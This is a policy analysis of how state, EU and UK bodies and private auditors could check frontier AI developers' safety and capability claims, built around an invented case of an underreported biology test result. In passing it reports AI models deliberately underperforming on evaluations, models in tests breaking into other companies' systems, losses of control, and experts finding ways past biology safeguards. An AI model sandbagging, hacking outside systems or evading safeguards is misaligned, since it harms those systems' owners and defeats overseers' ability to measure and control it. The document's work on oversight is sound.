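Journalists and watchdog groups can compare public documents, which is how The Midas Project noticed that OpenAI's system cards did not mention the risk tiers in its framework. Such a comparison would not have revealed an unreported biology result. Academics and rival companies can also test a released model themselves, but the public version refuses many dangerous questions, and they can't see how the developer tested it. Even evaluators who work with developers often get little more access. The Future of Life Institute (2026) points out that outside evaluators usually have to query a model through the same kind of interface customers use, without seeing its internal workings. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 before release, it warned that its setup would not reliably catch the model deliberately underperforming.

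The OpenAI case shows how much more investigators can learn by asking than by reading public disclosures. According to the state's complaint, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to California's investigators more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two counts may not use the same definition. But the investigation began only because of a public attack, and the state would have had no such reason to ask about a biology test. ARI expects that, without outside verification, SB 53 may be enforced only in fairly egregious cases.

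### The work in a false-statement case

Once the attorney general doubts the claim, the office's next step is to obtain the logs and drafts. In the OpenAI case, the office announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later. It could move quickly partly because OpenAI had already published a technical report on the attack. A biology result the developer never mentioned would take longer to find. The office's inquiry into OpenAI's plan to change its corporate structure took a year and a half and ended in negotiated concessions, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

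In the invented case, the investigators would ask for records of every run of the biology quiz, the exact model version used in each, the drafts of the transparency report, and the messages of whoever chose the final wording. The developer could withhold some drafts if its lawyers had commented on them, because the law protects confidential legal advice. SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep their test logs, so the office should tell the developer early to preserve them.

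Comparing the logs with the published sentence is the easiest step. An analyst could re-mark 50 answers in a day. Finding the 46% run in a large developer's records might take much longer, because the company may have run automated tests on many interim versions of the model. That search requires patience and database skills more than scientific skills.

The expert witness is harder to find. The state needs someone who can explain to a judge why one attempt per question was too few, and defend that view against the developer's own expert. California judges may exclude expert opinions based on speculation, as the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), so the witness would probably need to cite published research on elicitation or the developer's own 46% run. Few people have this expertise, and developers employ many of them. One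 adviser to the Carnegie report on SB 53 has since joined OpenAI, as Singer and colleagues disclose.

The cost of such a case has to be guessed from other work. In its 2026–27 budget request, California's Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, asked for three posts and $1.1 million a year to pursue illegal online gambling. It expected to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years and needing software consultants and expert witnesses, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Those figures imply:

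cost per case = 3 years × $1.1 million ÷ (1 or 2 cases) ≈ $1.7 million to $3.3 million

If a case about AI testing cost as much as a gambling case, the state would lose money on any single-violation case, even if it won SB 53's $1 million maximum. Such a case could still be worth bringing to set a precedent or deter others. But a budget-conscious office would favour cases with many violations, or sue under the Unfair Competition Law, as California did in its OpenAI case. Penalties under that law go into a fund that pays for more consumer protection work.

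### The work in an adequacy review

A regulator reviewing the invented developer's testing must first choose the tests that matter. This takes almost no computing, but it does take a biologist who knows which steps defeat amateurs, a statistician who can say how many questions are enough, and ideally someone with access to intelligence about real attackers. A mistake here would undermine everything that follows, because even a flawless test of the wrong skill doesn't help the regulator judge the decision to release.

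The regulator then needs access to the model. For the biology quiz, it could send questions to a helpful-only version running on the developer's computers. To give the model extra training, it may need the weights or a developer willing to run the training under supervision. If the regulator holds the weights of a model that refuses nothing, it must protect them from thieves, including foreign governments, so it needs security engineers and vetted staff before testing begins. The model may also be unreleased. OpenAI said the models involved in the Hugging Face attack included GPT-5.6 and a more capable one it had not released, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

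Elicitation is the most skilled part of the work and has no obvious end. Engineers keep going until more effort stops raising the score, and they need to be at least as good at this as the developer. If the regulator's team gets 31% on the biology quiz, it has not shown that the developer's 28% was adequate, because both teams may have missed the same ability. A much higher score would be more informative, because it would show that the developer had missed something.

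Running the tests can be cheap. Suppose the regulator asks 200 questions with ten attempts each, and each answer uses 10,000 tokens, the word fragments in which companies price their models. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, the bill is:

200 × 10 × 10,000 = 20 million tokens, or about $500

Tests in which a model works through a long task cost more. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21,730 such runs, across nine models and nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each. Runs with the most capable models or the longest tasks can cost many times that.

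People's time often costs more than computing. Suppose a reviewer wants to check a developer's claim that its model seriously misbehaves in one task in 400, to within half of that rate either way. With p = 1/400, the number of tasks required is:

n ≈ (1.96 ÷ 0.5)² × (1 − p) ÷ p ≈ 6,100

At $2 a run, the computing would cost about $12,000. Spending ten minutes on each transcript would take one person more than 1,000 hours, about six months of full-time work. The reviewer could have another model pick out suspicious transcripts, but would then have to check how many it missed.

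Trials with people take even longer. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), the research organisation RAND had teams of three plan an attack on paper, some with a language model and some without. Each team had up to seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours. A dozen such teams could use up to 2,880 hours, not counting the time experts spend judging the plans.

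Finally, the regulator has to defend its judgement in court. It needs a frozen copy of the model, the complete logs, and testers who can explain every choice, possibly years later. Regulators can lose such cases. In 2009 the European Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion over rebates to computer makers, relying partly on its own economic test of whether an equally efficient rival could have competed. In 2022 the EU's General Court found errors in that analysis and annulled the fine, and the Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2024. The Commission lost even though it had far more experience with economic evidence than it has with AI evaluations.

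The table sets the steps side by side for the invented case. The times are rough estimates, not published figures.

| Step | Skills | Access | Computing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *False statement* | | | | |
| Learn of the claim | Reading system cards, handling tips | Public documents, insiders | None | Unpredictable |
| Obtain logs and drafts | Lawyers, records specialists | Subpoena | Very little | Months, longer if the developer resists |
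| Compare them with the text | An analyst who can read test logs | The developer's records | Very little | Days to weeks |
| Present an expert witness | A specialist in AI testing | The same records | Little or none | Weeks of work during a case of perhaps three years |
| *Adequacy review* | | | | |
| Choose the tests | Biologists, statisticians | The developer's file | None | Weeks |
| Get secure access | Security engineers, lawyers | Model without refusals, perhaps its weights | High if the regulator hosts the model | Weeks to months |
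| Elicit full ability | Machine learning engineers | The same | Modest for prompting, high for extra training | Weeks |
| Run the tests | Engineers, expert graders | The same | About $500 for the quiz | Days for the quiz, months for a trial with people |
| Defend the result in court | Lawyers and the original testers | Frozen model, full logs | Possible repeat runs | Years |

A false-statement case takes little work mainly when the developer's own records contradict what it published. If they don't, the state may have to test the model itself.

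### What hands-on testing takes

The UK government's AI Security Institute is a useful measure of what adequacy review requires. It tests frontier models, often before release, but developers cooperate voluntarily, and it has no power to demand access or penalise anyone. The government gave its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, £100 million in initial funding in 2023. By 2025, the institute put its budget at about £66 million a year and had more than 100 technical staff. It has priority access to publicly funded supercomputers.

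The institute does a lot of research that a regulator could leave to others, so reviewing files would cost less than its budget suggests. But each review takes longer as safeguards improve. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way past the older model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the newer one.

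A rough calculation suggests the minimum staff. Suppose six developers each release four models a year, and a regulator tests each model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. That makes 72 tests a year. If each test takes three people one month, the regulator needs 216 person-months, or 18 full-time testers. They would have no time left to build new tests, and the regulator would also need managers, security staff and lawyers. It could manage with fewer people by testing only the models that worry it most, which is how the EU's law would work in practice.

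### California's team

The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed giving the Department of Justice eight positions and $2.2 million to implement SB 53, falling to $2.1 million a year afterwards. As of March 2026, the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee had not decided on the request. California's fiscal year starts in July, so the money could not arrive until six months after SB 53 took effect.

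While the bill was still in the legislature, the department had asked for eight posts for lawyers, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, plus money for outside consultants, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The list includes no specialist in testing AI models. The bill then also required the attorney general to receive and review incident reports. Lawmakers later gave that job to the Office of Emergency Services, but the request stayed at eight, so the team should have more time for cases than the original estimate assumed. Based on the gambling unit's figures, $2.1 million a year would support two to four cases at a time.

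That might be enough for a law that concerns a handful of companies, especially since the office can move staff from elsewhere. The whole department has about 6,000 posts, and it sued OpenAI without waiting for a case under SB 53. But AI systems from Anthropic, Google and Meta also broke into other companies' systems during tests, according to AWP's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*. To treat those companies the same way, the office would have to examine three more sets of records.

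Another bill, SB 69, would have required the department to hire or train legal and technical specialists in AI. The department estimated that this would take 28 posts and $7 million a year, according to the California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 69* (2025). The committee held the bill back in August 2025 (LegiScan's *CA SB69*). In February 2026, Bonta told Reuters that his office was building in-house expertise anyway, through an AI oversight, accountability and regulation programme, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. The programme's staff numbers do not seem to be public. Even the 28 posts would have covered every kind of AI case, including chatbots that harm children.

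The Office of Emergency Services receives developers' confidential summaries of risk from models they use internally, through an online portal run by its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. These summaries could reveal a false public claim. If one described the 46% run while the system card said "below expert level", a careful reader would spot the conflict. But SB 53 doesn't make the office responsible for checking the summaries against what developers publish, and the proposed budget gave it two posts and $618,000 a year to set up the reporting channels. The act also requires the office to limit access to staff who need to know, and it isn't clear whether that would include the attorney general's investigators. It is encouraging that Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report while at Oxford, now works at the office.

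### New York's office and its fees

New York instead charges large developers for its office's costs. No budget, headcount or fee appears to be public yet. The charge could be small for the companies. If the office cost $5 million a year and six developers split it equally, each would pay about $830,000, less than 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the act covers. A $5 million budget would be more than twice what California's governor proposed for the attorney general's work on SB 53. Fees protect the office somewhat from cuts when the state's tax income falls, but regulators that depend on an industry's fees can become reluctant to upset it.

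The office can draw on the Department of Financial Services' long experience of examining banks and insurers. Loring expects it to treat AI developers much as the department treats financial firms under its cybersecurity rules, with detailed document requests and settlements that require companies to change how they operate. This experience suits the false-statement approach well, because bank examiners know how to request every version of a risk report and compare them with what the company told the public. But they have no experience of eliciting a model's abilities, so the office would have to hire or contract people with that experience to judge the tests themselves.

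### The EU AI Office

The Commission has the strongest legal powers of these bodies and the hardest job. When it set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers and economists. The office also coordinates the rest of the AI Act and promotes European AI research and business, and only one of its original five units was devoted to safety, so the number of testers is presumably much lower than the planned total. The AI Office therefore looks small beside the UK institute, although the institute has nothing to enforce.

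The Commission has tried to buy some of the missing skills. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, with separate lots for chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. It also created the post of lead scientific adviser to guide the office's work on general-purpose models. The scientific panel, which according to Uuk has Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, doesn't replace a permanent team, because its members have other jobs and testing a model for several weeks takes more time than giving advice. If the Commission appoints outside experts to run an evaluation, it must find people with no stake in the company.

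The secure test environments the Commission is building would address the access problem. A spokesperson said the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them but did not say which models it would test, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until the environments work, the Commission can use its legal right to test a model on the developer's own systems. This is cheaper but leaves the evaluators dependent on the company's computers and engineers.

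The civil society organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain think this isn't enough. Their November 2026 open letter called for full enforcement and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, such as how much computing they use and how their models score on evaluations. A developer that understated the computing used in training could avoid the Act's strictest duties. Checking that figure requires accountants and engineers who can read a data centre's records, but not biologists.

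The letter comes from people who have long argued for strict AI rules, so its call for more capacity is no surprise. But the comparison with Britain supports its case on the evaluations. The EU, unlike the UK institute, has a legal right to open the model and to fine a company that refuses. One large fine could cover the cost of a hundred testers many times over, although the money would go to the EU's general budget and the Commission would still have to find the posts. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU charges the largest online platforms a yearly fee for their supervision. The AI Act has no such fee, and adding one would require new legislation.

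## Can outside auditors supply the missing judgement?

A state without its own testers could leave some of the checking to private outsiders. Illinois, California, the White House and the EU are all trying versions of this. Press reports tend to call them all audits, but an outsider who signs off on a developer's testing may be certifying any of three things.

An outside auditor may certify that the developer's statements match its records, that it followed its own framework, or that its testing was good enough. People who audit accounts or internal controls could do much of the first two jobs, but judging the testing takes a tester's skills and often a new test.

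The difference matters most for a developer that honestly publishes "14 of 50 correct, one attempt at each" and has not committed to stronger testing in its framework. It could pass an audit of its statements and its framework every year.

### Illinois: a yearly compliance audit

Press accounts of Illinois's SB 315 suggest that it requires safety inspections. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* refers to "independent inspections of AI systems". According to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*, the largest companies must prove that their most powerful systems are safe before releasing them to the public.

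The text enacted by the Illinois General Assembly requires neither. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large if that is later, a large developer must hire a third party each year to audit its "compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section requires developers to follow the framework and publish transparency reports, and bans materially false or misleading statements. The auditor therefore has to check both the developer's statements and its conduct under the framework. The audit doesn't cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections.

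The ban's good-faith exemption could lead either a judge or an auditor to evaluate the tests themselves. But the auditor only has to describe whether the developer "substantially complied" and list any material deviations, and a cautious auditor might leave a disputed scientific question to the attorney general.

Another clause offers some support for a broader audit. It lets Illinois accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own law only if the federal rule also requires audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks", which sounds closer to a review of the tests. But the clause that creates the Illinois audit is narrower, and a court would probably give it more weight.

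The auditor is entitled to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The act does not mention access to the model. A developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. Under those conditions, an auditor could re-mark 50 logged answers but would probably need the developer's agreement to rerun the quiz.

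An auditor who reads the logs every year might find an unreported 46% run, and a developer that expects this has a reason to report the result. But a misleading claim published just after one audit could go uncorrected for about a year, until the next.

The attorney general may not see everything the auditor found. The National Law Review reports that the state receives full audit reports, but under the enacted text the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency receive only redacted copies. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards, so investigators could still seek it by subpoena. The act also exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently foresaw that officials might obtain one.

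The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text penalizes a developer that fails to have the audit done, with the same maximum penalties as for a false statement. Its penalty section covers only developers. An auditor who signed a false report would risk punishment under other laws, such as those against fraud, and the loss of other clients.

### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

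California dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 in 2025. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, which CIO Dive described as a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI models.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations". To qualify, an auditor must show expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. This is roughly the expertise needed to judge whether testing was good enough. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and the agency must have procedures for suspending a verifier over conflicts of interest or false statements in its reports.

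However, SB 813 defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". For catastrophic risk, the main such law is SB 53. A verifier with the skills to reject the 50-question quiz would therefore have reason to do so in a covered audit only if the developer's framework or published claims made the quiz's quality relevant. SB 813 also does not require any developer to hire a verifier or undergo an audit.

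The bill originally gave outside assessors a larger role. The digests of successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describe an early version under which the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models as safe. These bodies could have withdrawn certificates from models that no longer met their requirements. If someone sued over an injury, the developer of a certified model would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the injured person could have tried to rebut this. Legislators removed that presumption. A later draft still counted an assessment against an "advanced safety standard" as a covered audit, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the signed act does not.

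The remaining reward for an audit is modest. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the act is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. A developer might also cite a clean audit to show that a disputed statement was reasonable and qualifies for SB 53's good-faith exemption. Judges would have to decide how much the audit proves, and one that never examined the quiz should prove little about it.

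AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered people may not offer or conduct covered AI audits, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not take on a client if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and may not seek a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the digest of the signed act mentions no waiting period.

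The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. According to Citizen Portal's summary of the hearing, its witness argued that there are no objective standards for judging an AI auditor's quality, and that a registry without them would encourage questionable audits and create distrust. The Chamber represents businesses that auditors would examine, so it has an interest in saying this, but the point is fair. Registration means the agency can discipline an auditor, but it is little evidence that the auditor can elicit a model's full ability.

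The dates are also mismatched, because Illinois's audits start a year before California's registry has to open. Senator Wiener suggested in February that mandatory audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

### The White House accord

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside assessment, and a board committee to receive the results.

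The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Suppose a developer intends a filter to block 90% of dangerous biology questions. An evaluator who attacked the filter and found that it blocked only 60% would have learned something that comparing documents could not reveal. But the company decides what it intends, so the evaluator wouldn't have to say whether 90% was enough, or whether a 28% score had justified releasing a model with no filter at all.

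The companies have not agreed on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though they plan to meet and set standards. The outside evaluator reports to the company's own board committee, and the four promises do not include publishing the findings. SB 53 may still give the accord some force, because a company that falsely claimed in public that its safeguards had been independently assessed would be making a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

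### How the EU plans to grade evaluators

Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories must test a model with systemic risk themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. Exceptions include a model that is as safe as another that has already been through the process, and a developer that searched early but couldn't find anyone qualified. In the invented case, an outside evaluator would run its own biology tests, and the AI Office could compare the results with the developer's 28%. The evaluator supplies evidence about whether the developer's testing was good enough, and the Commission makes the judgement.

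This works only if the evaluator is competent and independent, so the AI Office wants to score evaluators on both. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the proposal, which experts from 19 organisations discussed at a workshop in July 2026. Under the proposal, evaluators should know the subject, such as biology or cybersecurity, have the skills to test for systemic risk, and be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants liked the idea but raised concerns, and some suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The office published its response in October as its current view, which it may revise.

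The table compares these schemes with the FRONTIER Act, the bill in Congress that would create licensed private verifiers.

| Scheme | What the outsider certifies or tests | Compulsory? | Who chooses the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Statements and compliance with the developer's own framework | Yes, from 2028 | The developer |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Controls needed to comply with state law | No | The developer |
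| White House accord | Whether controls work as the company intended | No | The company |
| EU Code of Practice | The model itself, as evidence for the AI Office | For signatories, with exceptions | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | For the biggest developers, if it passes | The developer, among licensed verifiers |

### Evaluators inside the company

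Most outside testers get a model shortly before release and query it for a few weeks. Embedded evaluation, as defined in the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, would instead give qualified outsiders "employee-like access" to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period, so that they can assess systemic risks.

In the invented case, an embedded evaluator could have asked why the team planned only one attempt per question, seen the 46% result the day it came in, and followed the argument about whether to mention it. The evaluator could also examine unreleased models the company uses internally, and compare the company's incident records with what it tells the public. California made that comparison for OpenAI only after the attack on Hugging Face.

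Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). A company could keep this promise of access with anything from a desk for three weeks to a permanent team that can read the training logs. In its November call, the Commission particularly invites people who have already conducted embedded evaluations or plan to do so soon, which suggests that it expects the practice to be under way somewhere, though it does not name any company or evaluator.

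The details are still open. The Commission cites a white paper by GovAI and a public letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, as examples of the approach. It also recommends the forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* as guides to what a proposal might contain. The AI Office will discuss the proposals at an online workshop in January 2027. Its list of questions indicates what a contract between a developer and an evaluator would have to settle.

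On access, the AI Office asks whether evaluators should see training data, logs of internal use, monitoring systems and incident records, and whether the developer should warn them before it uses a new training method. That warning could matter a great deal, because a new method may change a model's behaviour before anyone has designed a test for the change. The office also asks whether evaluators should work continuously, periodically or for a fixed term, and how to resolve disputes when they want to examine something outside the agreed scope. If the contract doesn't cover such disputes, the developer will decide them, since it controls the accounts and the building.

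The questions about publication are at least as important. OpenAI could have blocked parts of METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. An embedded evaluator would see far more confidential information than METR did, so a contract like METR's would let the company block almost anything the evaluator wrote. The AI Office asks when a developer may redact or delay a report, and whether evaluators should be free to publish the terms of their engagement and any access the company refused. It also asks whether a report should say if the redacted material affects its conclusions. One published sentence, such as "the company refused us the records of its biology tests", would give outsiders a reason to discount the company's other claims without revealing anything dangerous.

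The office's questions about evaluators' qualifications include how to credit them for earlier work that a confidentiality agreement stops them from showing, and whether a regulator should grade them publicly. The office also asks which risks embedded evaluators could and couldn't assess well. An evaluator inside a company is well placed to see whether staff ignored warnings, but would still need biologists to run a laboratory trial to learn whether a model helps amateurs.

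The office also raises cooling-off periods and rotation, and bank supervision shows why they may be needed. American regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report, based on interviews with its staff, found that examiners had become too deferential to the banks and were afraid to speak up. The Fed paid these examiners, yet they still came to see things the banks' way, so changing who pays an embedded evaluator would not remove the danger. Regular rotation might reduce it, but each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works.

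### When the audited company pays: pollution audits in Gujarat

In every scheme in the table, the developer chooses the outsider and will usually pay it as well. An outsider who wants next year's contract has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. Illinois and California forbid making an auditor's fee depend on the result, and Illinois also forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other. Neither state stops a developer from replacing an auditor whose report it disliked.

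The best evidence on whether this matters comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where certain polluting plants had to commission a yearly environmental audit from a private firm certified by the state's pollution regulator. Auditors measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the regulator, but the plant picked the auditor and negotiated the fee. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, conducted with the regulator.

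The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. The old system continued for the control group of 240. For the other 233, they changed four things. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, where previously the plant had chosen its own. They paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool. An independent team repeated a random 20% of the readings soon after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors whose readings were close to the repeat measurements earned more.

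Under the old system, the reports were badly wrong. For particulate matter (soot and dust), auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the repeat measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which strongly suggests that some were falsified. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't.

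The treated plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would put the average treated plant at about the 42nd percentile of the control group, a moderate improvement. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from accurate reports because the regulator mainly penalized extreme violations.

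Some auditors worked in both groups at once. They reported more truthfully under the new rules but not under the old ones, so they already knew how to take a correct reading. Their certification alone had not been enough to make them report it. This matters for California's registry, which resembles what Gujarat had before the experiment more than what the researchers added.

Even for factories, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements, because the researchers introduced most of the changes together. A legislature that adopted only one of them could not count on the same result.

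### How much carries over to AI?

The pressure on auditors would probably be stronger in AI, because there are so few clients. A Gujarati auditor who offended one plant's managers lost one potential client among hundreds. If six large developers buy all the audits, an auditor who offends one of them could lose a sixth of the market, and the other five would soon hear that the auditor was difficult.

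Central payment would be the easiest of the Gujarat changes to copy. Illinois already makes each large developer pay a share of the state's cost of administering the act. If the act were amended, the state could collect audit fees the same way, then choose and pay the auditors itself. Developers would still bear the cost, but auditors would have no reason to fear losing a contract over a critical report.

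Random assignment is harder with a small pool. Suppose only three organisations can test a frontier model for biological risk. Each developer would have a one-in-three chance of drawing the same evaluator as last year, and could easily keep on good terms with all three. One of the three might also be advising a competitor or hoping for research funding from a developer. Rules strict enough to prevent these conflicts could leave nobody to assign.

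Repeat measurements carry over well for an audit of records. A second auditor could open the same logs, count the correct answers and see at once whether the first had copied them accurately. They carry over much less well to new tests, because two honest teams can get different results. Suppose both give the invented model 50 fresh questions with one attempt each, and its true success rate is 28%. The typical chance difference between their scores is:

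√(2 × 0.28 × 0.72 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.09

At 95% confidence, the two scores could therefore differ by up to about 18 percentage points through luck alone, which is the gap between 28% and 46%. Cutting that margin to five points would require about 620 questions per team. Even then, a large gap might mean only that the second team was better at elicitation. A wide gap between an auditor's reading and the repeat measurement was good evidence of a false report in Gujarat, but in AI testing it may be evidence that someone honest ran a weak test.

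A regulator could still learn from the gap if it did not treat every difference as misconduct. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order repeat assessments of this kind. The European Commission could use its own evaluations to check the evaluators that developers hire, but probably not at random, because Article 92 limits when it can evaluate a model.

The largest difference is that Gujarat's regulator had already set a legal limit, so the auditors only had to report a number truthfully. No state has decided how capable a model may be, or how hard a developer must try to find out, so even an AI auditor with perfect incentives would have to choose the standard as well as measure against it. Two independent, well-paid auditors could disagree about the 50-question quiz even if neither was corrupt.

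Plants in Gujarat cut their emissions partly because the regulator could act on an accurate report, in some cases by closing them down. In Illinois, the attorney general would have no violation to pursue if an honest report described a weak test that the developer's framework allowed.
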